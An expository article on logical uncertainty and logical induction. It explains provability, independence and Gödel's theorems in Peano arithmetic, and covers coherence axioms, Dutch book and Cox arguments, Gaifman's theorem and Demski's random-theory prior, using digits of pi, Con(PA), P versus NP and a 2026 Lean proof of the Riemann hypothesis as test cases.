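# Logical Induction, Classical Logic and the Probability of Provable Statements

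## Provable, refutable and independent statements

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty that more thought or computation could reduce without any new observation. For example, the definition of pi fixes its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit, but nobody has computed it. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth, and points out that standard accounts of uncertain belief do not capture this reasoning. Those accounts require a reasoner to be certain already of everything that follows from the axioms.

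Logical induction is a theory of how a computer program can give sensible probabilities to mathematical sentences before it has proofs of them. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced it in 2016. Some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved, and for others nobody knows whether a proof exists. Whether one theory of probability can handle all of these depends first on what it means for axioms to settle a sentence.

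### Theories and proofs

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with rules of proof. The standard theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, successor (the next number, written S), addition and multiplication, and the usual logical vocabulary. Two axioms state that zero is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. Four equations give the rules for addition and multiplication: x + 0 = x, x + S(y) = S(x + y), x · 0 = 0, and x · S(y) = x · y + x. The remaining axioms express induction. If 0 has a property that the language can express, and the successor of every number with that property also has it, then all numbers have it.

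A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 uses little more than the equations for addition: 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4. A machine can check such a list line by line. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that computers generally do this work for serious theorems, because the proofs have too many steps for people to check. A program can also list the theorems of PA endlessly by running through all finite strings of symbols and keeping the correct proofs.

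A sentence is provable in PA, or PA proves it, if it is the last line of a proof from PA's axioms. It is refutable if PA proves its negation, decidable if it is provable or refutable, and independent of PA if it is neither. These terms are relative to a theory, so a sentence independent of PA may well be provable in a stronger one, such as the set theory ZFC, which is enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

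A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds of the ordinary whole numbers, whether or not anyone can prove it. It can be provable without having been proved, because a proof may exist as a mathematical object for centuries before anyone writes it down, or be too long for anyone ever to write. Even when a known procedure is certain to find the answer, people may lack the time and machinery to run it. Three sentences illustrate these differences and make good test cases for a theory of logical uncertainty.

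### A digit of pi

For every n, PA either proves or refutes the sentence "the nth decimal digit of pi is 7".

A program can find the nth decimal digit of pi by keeping pi between two fractions and narrowing the gap until both agree on that digit. Archimedes showed that pi lies between 223/71 and 22/7, or about 3.1408 and 3.1429. Both bounds begin 3.14, so the first two decimals must be 1 and 4. The third could still be 0, 1 or 2, so the program has to find tighter bounds. Pi is irrational, so it never equals a fraction at which a digit changes. For every n, the two bounds therefore eventually agree on the nth digit, and the program stops.

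When a program computes the nth digit of pi, its run is a finite sequence of states, and each state follows from the last by adding, multiplying and comparing particular whole numbers. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves every correct statement of that kind, such as 2 + 2 = 4. A single large number can code the whole sequence, so although PA has no symbol for pi, its language can express the claim that the nth digit is 7 as "given n, the program stops with output 7". A finished run can be converted step by step into a proof. If the output is 7, PA proves the sentence. If the output is 3, PA refutes the sentence by proving that the output is 3, that the program has only one output for each input, and that 3 is not 7.

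The sentence is still decidable when n = 10¹⁰⁰, but the known methods cannot decide it in practice. They need at least roughly n steps to reach the nth digit, and a machine running at 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10³⁵ steps by now.

### The consistency of PA

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can number them, and checking a proof then becomes a calculation with its number. The language of PA can therefore express the statement "no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1". This statement, written Con(PA), is the second test case.

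Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). The theorem also applies to any other consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom yields a theory that trivially proves Con(PA) but cannot prove its own consistency.

Con(PA) is independent of PA only if PA also fails to refute it. PA's consistency alone does not guarantee this, because a consistent theory can prove false statements. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC plus the false axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) points out that Lean, a widely used proof system, can construct a model of this theory, meaning a structure in which all its axioms hold.

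PA does not refute Con(PA) if its theorems are true of the whole numbers. If PA refuted Con(PA), it would prove that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. No such number exists if PA is consistent, so PA would have proved something false. Mathematicians generally accept that PA's theorems are true, and ZFC proves this by constructing the set of whole numbers and verifying PA's axioms there. ZFC therefore proves Con(PA), while PA neither proves nor refutes it. The common statement "Con(PA) is independent of PA if PA is consistent" omits the assumption that PA's theorems are true.

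### P versus NP

Suppose someone asks for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it contains only 44,850 pairs. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who uses this example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), notes that nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying all the groups. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input. The class P contains those that a computer can answer in polynomial time from scratch. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same.

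When Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026, nobody knew whether the third test case, "P ≠ NP", was provable, refutable or independent in either PA or ZFC. He firmly believes that it is true and equally firmly expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". The first belief is about truth, and the second is about what will be proved by a certain date. A reader objected to the second, arguing that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that slower research has already settled questions that looked hopeless.

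Recent events give the objection some weight. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the conjecture as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP itself. The conjecture is that circuits that only add and multiply must grow faster than every fixed power of n to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n × n table of numbers. The new theorem does not imply P ≠ NP, which is a claim about all efficient programs.

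### Universal arithmetical sentences

Some sentences claim that every whole number passes a certain test, where a computer can carry out the test on any given number in finite time. Logicians call these Π1 sentences, or universal arithmetical sentences. Fermat's Last Theorem is one. It states that aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ has no solution in positive whole numbers with k at least 3, and a computer can check any proposed a, b, c and k, which can be coded as one number. Con(PA) is another. It states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, which a computer can also check for any given number.

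If a universal arithmetical sentence is independent of PA, it is true. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the sentence were false. Then some particular number would fail the test.
2. Running the test on that number is a finite computation, so PA would prove that the number fails, just as it proves facts about the digits of pi. PA would thereby refute the sentence.
3. An independent sentence is one that PA does not refute. So no number fails, and the sentence is true.

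"True" here means true of the ordinary whole numbers. PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain 0, 1, 2 and so on together with extra elements larger than all of them. An independent universal sentence is false in some of these structures, but only because one of the extra elements fails the test.

By this argument, anyone who proved in a theory such as ZFC that a universal sentence is independent of PA would also have proved the sentence in that theory. The argument yields nothing new for Con(PA), because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so calling any sentence independent of PA already presupposes that PA is consistent.

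This argument does not extend to all sentences. P ≠ NP has a more complicated form: for every program with a polynomial time limit, there is some input on which the program gets the wrong answer. If P ≠ NP were false, some fast program would be right on every input, but there might be no finite computation that shows this. A proof that P ≠ NP is independent of PA would therefore not, by this argument, show whether P ≠ NP is true. The argument is even less applicable to the continuum hypothesis, a sentence about sizes of infinite sets that is independent of ZFC.

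### The Riemann hypothesis

For most of its history the Riemann hypothesis was unsettled too. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros except an easily described "trivial" set lie on one line, the complex numbers with real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if this is true, the number of primes below any bound stays as close as possible to the standard estimate. Riemann had no proof. He called his claim "very probable" and moved on, in a passage that Aaronson (2026) quotes at the top of his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

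Although the Riemann hypothesis is about complex numbers, it is equivalent to a universal arithmetical sentence. Jeffrey Lagarias gave an especially simple version in 2002. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true if and only if σ(n) ≤ H + eᴴ · ln H for every n ≥ 1. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality narrowly holds. If it failed for some n, a finite calculation would show it.

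On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, some 17 million lines of Lean code that he had obtained with Anthropic's models. The hypothesis went from unproved to proved, but its truth and its provability in any theory did not change. The proof exposed no mistake in logic by a reasoner who had given the hypothesis a probability of 90 percent the day before.

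When no person has read a proof through, it matters exactly what the computer has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) stresses the difference between a statement and its proof. A careless Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that lets the numbers be zero compiles, though it is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a proof of some other wrongly written statement could be valid without proving the intended theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis this danger was small. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched it to the theorem that Alpöge's code proves. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof relies only on Lean's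 three standard axioms. Several separately written checkers accepted it. One of them, con-leche, has itself been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a proof of a false statement. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recounts how it was created.

So the Riemann hypothesis is provable in Lean's theory, which is far stronger than PA. According to *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lean proves the same sentences of arithmetic as ZFC plus the axiom that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove that even one exists. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) explains that if it could, ZFC would prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second theorem.

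A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a strong theory would not show that PA proves it, because a strong theory can prove universal arithmetical sentences that a weaker one cannot. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that a type theory similar to Lean's proves one such sentence, the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove this sentence, so neither can PA, which is weaker than ZF.

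Lean's theory proves everything that PA proves about arithmetic, so if PA refuted the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean proof would make Lean's theory inconsistent. If Lean's theory is consistent, the hypothesis is therefore either provable in PA or independent of it, and by the three-step argument it is true in both cases.

Deciding between the two would require a proof that uses only PA's axioms, or an argument that no such proof exists. It would be hard to determine the answer from the Lean code. Even showing that a Lean proof doesn't need inaccessible cardinals is difficult in practice, as Kevin Buzzard explained in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users. Lean's type theory uses "universes", which correspond to those cardinals, throughout. An abstract for a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge describes work towards a tool that would automatically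 check whether a Lean proof can be replayed in ZFC. ZFC is much stronger than PA, so a successful replay would still leave the question about PA open.

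## Why coherent probability agrees with classical logic on provable statements

If a reasoner is certain of PA's axioms, the standard laws of probability require it to assign probability 1 to every sentence PA proves and 0 to every sentence PA refutes. For example, a reasoner betting on whether an uncomputed digit of pi is 7 must assign the claim probability 0 or 1, because PA either proves or refutes it.

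### The coherence axioms

A probability assignment gives each sentence A of a language a number P(A) from 0 to 1. Yuan calls an assignment coherent if it obeys three axioms:

- Truth: a trivially true sentence, such as "0 = 0", has probability 1.
- Equivalence: if A and B are logically equivalent, then P(A) = P(B).
- Additivity: P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Two sentences are logically equivalent if each follows from the other by the rules of logic alone, without the axioms of arithmetic. Additivity means, for example, that the chance of rain equals the chance of rain with wind plus the chance of rain without wind.

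A reasoner who is certain of PA also gives each of its axioms probability 1. This fixes the probability of every provable and refutable sentence, in five steps:

1. P(A) + P(not A) = 1. By additivity, P(0 = 0) is the sum of P(0 = 0 and A) and P(0 = 0 and not A). The left side is 1, and the two sentences on the right are equivalent to A and to "not A".
2. If B follows from A by logic, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Additivity splits P(B) into P(B and A) and P(B and not A). Here "B and A" is equivalent to A, so P(B) is P(A) plus something that is not negative.
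3. If A and B both have probability 1, so does "A and B". By step 2, P(A and not B) is at most P(not B), which is 0. Additivity then gives P(A and B) = P(A) = 1.
4. Every theorem has probability 1. A proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms. Let C be the single sentence that joins them with "and". Repeating step 3 gives P(C) = 1. The theorem follows from C by logic, so by step 2 its probability is also 1.
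5. Every refutable sentence has probability 0, because its negation is a theorem.

Step 4 requires only that a proof exist, even if no one has found it. The argument also requires PA to be consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves both 0 = 1 and its negation, and no coherent assignment can give both probability 1.

Logical omniscience means being certain of every logical consequence of one's beliefs. People fall short of it even in small cases. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) describes a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and uses one to check Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is true in all four rows, so a coherent reasoner gives it probability 1 from the start. The student begins unsure and grows more confident with each row, and Pettigrew does not consider this irrational.

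### Rules of inference as calculations

In classical logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If the conditional has probability 1, then P(A and not B) = 0, and additivity gives P(A) = P(A and B) ≤ P(B). So if P(A) = 1, then P(B) = 1, which is modus ponens (inferring B from A and "if A then B"). Likewise, if P(B) = 0, then P(A) = 0, which is modus tollens (inferring "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B").

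The calculation also works when the premises are uncertain. Suppose that "it is raining" has probability 0.9 and "if it is raining, the grass is wet" has probability 0.95. Then rain with dry grass has probability 0.05, so rain with wet grass has probability 0.85, and wet grass has probability at least 0.85. Classical logic is the special case with no uncertainty. Hosni and Landes (2023) point out in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* that the laws of probability reduce to ordinary truth tables when the only values allowed are 0 and 1.

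One can also translate "if A then B" as a conditional probability, as *Logic in the language of probability* does by writing P(B|A) = 1. Here P(B|A), the probability of B given A, is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Modus ponens is then the multiplication P(A) × P(B|A) = 1 × 1 = 1. The translation suits modus tollens less well, because its conclusion, P(A) = 0, leaves P(B|A) undefined.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If it is, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies the claim, so by the inequality P(A) ≤ P(B), a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. The paper notes that the statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

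The inequality requires the conditional "if 1 + 1 = 2, then B" to have probability 1. This conditional is true whenever B is true, but coherence guarantees it probability 1 only if PA proves it. The distinction makes no difference for digits of pi, since PA proves every true sentence of the form "the nth digit is 7", but it matters for Con(PA). "If 1 + 1 = 2, then Con(PA)" is true, but PA does not prove it, so a coherent reasoner may be less sure of Con(PA) than of 1 + 1 = 2.

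### Ten sentences about one digit

Suppose someone gives probability 1/10 to each of the ten sentences "the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is 0", "… is 1" and so on up to 9. This assignment violates at least one axiom, even though the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for ten alternatives of which exactly one is true. The five steps show that one of the sentences must have probability 1 and the other nine 0.

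Additivity allows each digit sentence to have probability 1/10. For example, there could be ten worlds in which all of PA's axioms count as true and "and", "or" and "not" work as usual, but a different digit sentence counts as true in each. If the probability of a sentence is the fraction of these worlds in which it is true, each digit sentence gets 1/10 and "0 = 0" gets 1. Additivity holds because in every world where A is true, exactly one of B and "not B" is true.

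The equivalence axiom is the one that fails. Suppose the digit is 7, and let C again be the conjunction of the axioms used in a proof of this. C is logically equivalent to "C, and the digit is 7", because C implies that the digit is 7. But C is true in all ten worlds and has probability 1, while the longer sentence is true in only one and has probability 1/10. The same argument works for any other digit, so one can know that the axiom fails without knowing the digit, but not which of the ten sentences about the digit produces the violation.

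In nine of the ten worlds, the axioms are true and so is a statement they refute. Whether a bettor may give such worlds nonzero probability depends on how strong the argument for the equivalence axiom is. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book argument, two well-known arguments for the laws of probability, are relevant to this question.

### What Cox's theorem assumes

The physicist Richard Cox set out to derive the laws of probability from general requirements on reasoning, without mentioning bets or frequencies. He considered the plausibility of a sentence A given information X. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, summarises a modern version of the requirements:

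- Plausibilities are real numbers.
- Logically equivalent sentences are equally plausible, and nothing is more plausible than a tautology, a sentence that is true by its logical form.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and never rises when that of A rises.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. The dependence is continuous, and strictly increasing in both.
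- The possible values leave no gaps: some sentences come as close as one likes to any given combination of plausibilities.

Cox's theorem states that any such system is probability theory on a different scale. One can convert its plausibilities, without changing their order, to numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability.

The second requirement already contains the equivalence axiom, so Cox's theorem gives no independent reason to accept that axiom. The requirement applies to all equivalent sentences, including those the reasoner has not noticed are equivalent. Critics have attacked every requirement on the list, but their complaint about this one did not concern unnoticed equivalences. Mark Colyvan objected that it presumes the law of the excluded middle, "A or not A". A reasoner who gave up that law but kept the requirement for another logic would still have to be omniscient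 about that logic.

Van Horn's own theorem shows how much unstated calculation the requirement can involve. He replaces Cox's list with four conditions, including equal plausibility for equivalent sentences, and derives that the probability of A given X is exactly the share of the truth assignments satisfying X that also satisfy A. If X is "p or q", three of the four assignments satisfy it and p is true in two of them, so p has probability 2/3. With 300 symbols there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments. Even deciding whether the probability is exactly 1 amounts to deciding whether A follows from X, and a polynomial-time method that always did this would prove that P = NP. The theorem covers only propositional logic, which cannot express "for every number".

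### What the Dutch book argument assumes

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used bets to argue for the laws of probability. Suppose a bettor who gives A probability p will buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. A Dutch book is a set of such trades that loses the bettor money however things turn out. De Finetti proved that a bettor avoids every Dutch book if and only if the bettor's prices agree with some assignment that obeys the laws of probability.

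The argument applies directly to logical truths. If a bettor prices a $1 ticket on a tautology at 90 cents, the bookmaker buys it and collects the dollar, so the bettor is certain to lose 10 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a sure loss like this for violations of each axiom of probability.

A bookmaker can sometimes profit from an incoherent bettor by knowing just one logical fact that the bettor doesn't. Let N be the output of a long calculation that neither of them has run. The bettor gives probability 1/2 to "N has exactly three divisors" and 1/2 to "N is a perfect square", treats them as independent, and so gives 1/4 to both being true. The bookmaker knows that a number with exactly three divisors is always the square of a prime. She buys two $1 tickets from the bettor, one on "N does not have exactly three divisors" for 50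 cents and one on "N has exactly three divisors and is a perfect square" for 25 cents. Exactly one of them must pay, so she makes 25 cents whatever N is.

A single ticket on a digit of pi can be enough to guarantee a loss. If a bookmaker has worked out that the digit is 3, she can sell a bettor a ticket on 7 for 10 cents, and it will never pay. A bet against a better-informed opponent, such as someone who has peeked into a closed box, is not normally a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Brad Armendt stipulates that the "cunning bettor" who exploits the victim has no information about the world that the victim lacks. Someone who has peeked does have such information, because the prize could have been in another box, and then the victim would have won. But by the usual standard, the bookmaker who computed the digit has none, because no logically possible world has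 a different digit there.

So the Dutch book argument also assumes that "however things turn out" covers only logically possible outcomes. According to Hosni and Landes, de Finetti tacitly assumed that classical logic settles the bets. The philosopher Ian Hacking questioned this in 1967. As Pettigrew explains, Hacking proposed counting every world the bettor has not yet ruled out, including some that further reasoning would exclude. The ticket on 7 is then no longer a sure loss, and the argument supports only a weaker rule.

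It isn't obvious what such an impossible world would be like. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, considers a chess player who walks into a checkmate in two moves. The player knew every rule and could have followed each step, so Schwarz doubts that the player believed in some impossible position where the move was safe. He thinks the player had the information and failed to put it together. This is a good objection to using impossible worlds to describe the player's mind, but we can still use them to price tickets, because that only requires each world to make each sentence true or false, as the ten imaginary worlds did.

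Dutch books also differ in how hard they are to find. If someone prices each of the ten sentences about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit at 10 cents, a sure loss exists, because nine of the tickets can never pay. But no bookmaker knows which nine, and buying one of each only returns the dollar they cost. A weaker condition could therefore rule out only the losses that a bookmaker with limited computing time could cause.

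### The "Logic as Probability" exchange

A series of posts on the discussion site LessWrong applied these arguments to a robot that has to bet on mathematics. Manfred (2014) opened the series on 26 January with *Foundations of Probability*. He asks what the robot should do when offered a bet on the last digit of the 3^^^3-th prime. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of 3 more than seven trillion levels high, so nobody could ever compute that prime. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the sensible price for each ending seems to be 25 cents.

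Manfred's third post in the series, *Logic as Probability*, argues that this price breaks the rules. Probability with complete certainty is the same as classical logic, and the robot is certain of the axioms, so the only correct assignment gives probability 1 to whatever follows from them and 0 to the negations. A robot that bets as if each ending had probability 1/4 departs from that assignment. Manfred concludes that "logical probability" needs some stranger foundation, not that the robot should refuse the bet.

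The argument requires that the axioms settle the prime's last digit and that the robot be certain of the axioms. The first condition holds because finding a prime by its position on the list is a finite computation, so PA proves the correct last digit and refutes the other three. As for the second, slight doubt about the axioms would not justify a probability of 1/4. The correct digit follows from the axioms used in its proof, so it must be at least as probable as those axioms taken together. To give it 1/4, the robot would have to give these basic axioms of arithmetic a joint probability of 1/4 or less.

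Manfred also writes that any departure from the correct assignment must violate the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), at some point. This isn't quite right, because four imaginary worlds, one for each ending, give probabilities that satisfy the product rule everywhere. The robot's mistake is giving some valid step of proof a probability less than 1. It may never have looked at that step, and might accept it at once if it did.

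On the remaining axiom, equivalence, Manfred said in the comments that Cox's theorem requires equal probabilities for equivalent sentences. One reader objected that knowing that x = 298 + 587 is not the same as knowing that x = 885, so a reasoner who has not done the sum may assign the two statements different probabilities. Manfred admitted that the requirement was not clear in the physicist E. T. Jaynes's version of the theorem, which they were discussing, and linked to a more explicit derivation. Van Horn's list confirms that he was right about the theorem. But this shows only that the robot fails to meet Cox's requirements, not that a reasoner with limited time ought to meet them.

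A robot that doesn't know the answers can lose money by imitating a coherent reasoner. In the long run, primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 equally often, by a theorem from the 1890s. Suppose the robot bets on the last digits of a thousand different primes and is certain of one digit each time, say 7. It pays up to $1,000 for tickets that return about $250. At 25 cents a ticket it would roughly break even, although every one of those prices is incoherent. A coherent reasoner would do better than either, but only because it would already know all the answers.

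Manfred had also appealed to Leonard Savage, who derived probabilities from seven conditions on choice that, in Manfred's summary, require an agent's actions to be "consistent in commonsensical ways". Wei Dai had a more general worry, and replied in a comment on the first post that one has to examine such conditions in detail before deciding that they apply. Wei Dai added that one could instead try various methods of handling logical uncertainty and see what works.

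In the discussion of *Logic as Probability*, Manfred limited his claim to statements that the axioms prove or disprove, and granted that other statements can have probabilities between 0 and 1. A commenter agreed that classical logic settles every digit of pi at once, and so cannot be the basis of a theory for betting on those digits. But people also have hunches about Con(PA), which is independent, and P ≠ NP, which is unsettled, so the commenter suggested that one might want a theory of logical uncertainty that covers all three uniformly.

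P ≠ NP is a difficult case for coherence because nobody currently knows whether PA proves it, refutes it or does neither. Suppose someone is certain of PA's axioms and gives P ≠ NP a probability of 95 percent. That probability is incoherent if PA proves or refutes P ≠ NP, but it may be coherent if P ≠ NP is independent of PA.

The Riemann hypothesis was in the same position until November 2026. The Lean proof showed that anyone who was certain of Lean's axioms and assigned the hypothesis a probability of 90 percent had been incoherent all along, even if all their inferences were sound.

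## What coherence allows for independent statements

PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so coherence does not require certainty about Con(PA), as it does about every digit of pi. Someone who is certain of PA's axioms can give Con(PA) a probability of 0.6 without breaking any law of probability. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman worked out exactly which probability assignments such a reasoner can make.

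### Gaifman's theorem

A completion of PA is a consistent set of sentences that contains all of PA's theorems and, for every sentence A, contains either A or "not A". The set of all sentences true of the whole numbers is one completion. Other completions contain false sentences that PA does not refute, such as "not Con(PA)". These completions describe structures with elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on.

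Gaifman's theorem states that a coherent assignment over PA, meaning one that gives PA's axioms probability 1, is equivalent to a probability measure over the completions of PA. P(A) is the probability that a completion drawn at random from this measure contains A. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes such an assignment as a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to assign truth values to sentences.

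One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose we draw completions at random, by any method, and let P(A) be the probability of drawing one that contains A. The axiom of truth holds because every completion contains "0 = 0". Equivalence holds because logically equivalent sentences belong to the same completions. Additivity holds because a completion that contains A also contains exactly one of "A and B" and "A and not B".

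For the other half, start with a coherent assignment P and use it to build a random completion:

1. List all the sentences of the language as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on.
2. Accept A₁ with probability P(A₁), and otherwise accept its negation.
3. Decide each later sentence in the same way, using its conditional probability given everything accepted so far.

By additivity, the total probability that the process accepts a sentence A, over all possible earlier decisions, is P(A). The process accepts every theorem of PA, because theorems have probability 1. The accepted sentences are also consistent. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, so PA would refute their conjunction, which would then have probability 0. This can't happen, because the process never takes a step with probability 0. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove a version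 of the theorem that also covers languages with extra symbols for empirical matters. Their proof also relies on the fact that a proof uses only finitely many sentences.

The nine imaginary worlds with a wrong value for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi are not completions, so a coherent assignment cannot give them any weight.

### The probability of Con(PA)

Some completions of PA contain Con(PA) and others contain its negation. If we give one completion of the first kind weight p and one of the second kind weight 1 − p, we get a coherent assignment in which Con(PA) has probability p. Here p can be any number from 0 to 1, including 0, even though Con(PA) is true.

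Coherence restricts how P(Con(PA)) relates to other probabilities. For example, Con(PA + Con(PA)) states that PA remains consistent when Con(PA) is added as an axiom. PA proves that this sentence implies Con(PA), because any contradiction that follows from PA alone also follows from PA with an extra axiom. Therefore P(Con(PA + Con(PA))) is at most P(Con(PA)).

Con(PA) and Con(PA + Con(PA)) can have different probabilities. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + Con(PA) does not prove its own consistency, so some completions contain Con(PA) but not the stronger sentence. Other completions contain both sentences or neither. If these three groups have weights 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, then Con(PA) has probability 0.9 and Con(PA + Con(PA)) has probability 0.7. Any other pair of probabilities is possible as long as the second is not larger than the first.

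Confidence that a strong theory is consistent sets a minimum probability for the consistency of weaker ones. ZFC proves that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, and PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, then so is PA + Con(PA). A coherent reasoner who gives Con(ZFC) a probability of 0.95 must therefore give Con(PA) and Con(PA + Con(PA)) at least 0.95 each.

A coherent assignment over PA must give probability 1 to true statements about computations that finish, such as finding a digit of pi. *Inductive Coherence* states this for all true statements about the behaviour of computations, but coherence over PA does not require certainty that a program runs forever if PA cannot prove that it does. Con(PA) is an example, since it is equivalent to the claim that a program searching for a PA proof of 0 = 1 never stops.

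### Why no program can compute a coherent assignment

No computable assignment is coherent over PA. An assignment is computable if some program, given any sentence and any margin of error, outputs a fraction within that margin of the sentence's probability, however long that takes.

The first part of the proof shows that no program can compute a completion of PA. Suppose a program D could decide, for every sentence, whether some particular completion contains it. Then one could write a program q that runs D on the sentence "q outputs 0", then outputs 1 if D answers yes and 0 if D answers no. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.) Because q halts, PA proves what it outputs. If q outputs 1, PA refutes "q outputs 0", although D answered that the completion contains it. If q outputs 0, PA proves "q outputs 0", although D answered that the completion lacks it. D is wrong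 in both cases, so no such program exists.

The second part shows that a computable coherent assignment P would make such a program possible:

1. Go through all sentences in order, and let C be the conjunction of those accepted so far. At the start, C is "0 = 0", which has probability 1.
2. For the next sentence A, additivity gives P(C and A) + P(C and not A) = P(C). Since P(C) is above 0, at least one of the two terms is too.
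3. Compute both terms more and more precisely until one is visibly above 0. Accept A if it is the first, and "not A" if it is the second.

Each decision takes finite time. As in the proof of Gaifman's theorem, the accepted sentences are consistent and include every theorem of PA. The program would therefore compute a completion of PA, which is impossible. Mercier and colleagues give a similar proof.

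*All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses a shorter argument. The reasoning about q applies to any program that always answers, with yes for every provable sentence and no for every refutable one, whatever it answers for the rest. A computable coherent assignment would give such a program, which could compute P(A) to within 1/4 and answer yes if the result is above 1/2. The requirements on decidable sentences are therefore enough to rule out a computable coherent assignment. A program that searches for proofs eventually settles every decidable sentence, but it runs forever on an independent one, and there is no general method for determining when it should stop searching and assign a number.

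Mercier and colleagues show that some coherent assignments over PA are still limit-computable, meaning that a program can output a series of estimates for each sentence that converges to its probability. One such program goes through the sentences in order and accepts each one unless it has found a contradiction with those already accepted. It keeps searching for contradictions and revises its decisions when it finds one. It changes its decision about any given sentence only finitely often, so its decisions converge to a completion of PA. A single completion gives only the probabilities 0 and 1, but a weighted average of several completions gives values in between.

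The output of such a program never shows how close its estimates are to their final values. It could output 0.99 for a sentence for a million years before moving to 0.01. Mercier and colleagues conclude that limit-computable probabilities are useless to finite beings. They also show that a program cannot produce even one-sided bounds that converge to the right values. If it could produce rising lower bounds for every sentence, the bounds for "not A" would supply falling upper bounds for A, and the assignment would be computable. The conclusion about uselessness is too strong if it is meant to cover every limit-computable method, because estimates with no guarantee for any single sentence might still be accurate on average over many sentences, long before they converge.

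### Demski's random theories

Coherence allows many probability measures, so a reasoner needs a further principle for choosing one. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed building a theory at random, one sentence at a time. He based this on algorithmic probability, which predicts sequences by favouring those that short programs can produce.

The construction starts with a random generator of sentences. It picks each symbol with a fixed probability, so long sentences are rare. To number a variable, for example, it repeatedly either adds one of the ten digits or stops, each with probability 1/11. The process then draws sentences from this generator forever, discarding any that contradict those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually keeps it.

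Each run of the process produces a completion, so by Gaifman's theorem the resulting probabilities are coherent. A provable sentence never contradicts the sentences kept so far, so the process keeps it as soon as the generator produces it, which eventually happens with probability 1. For any other sentence A, the kept sentences are always consistent with at least one of A and "not A", so the process eventually keeps one and can never add the other.

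Suppose the process starts with PA's axioms already in place. The first sentence drawn could be Con(PA) or its negation. PA is consistent with either, so both get probabilities above 0, as does every sentence that PA does not refute. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. The idea is that a reasoner should not hold extreme beliefs about mathematics without a basis in proof. The exact probability of Con(PA) depends on the details of the generator, so it has no deeper meaning. For example, adding a one-symbol abbreviation for Con(PA) to the language would change it.

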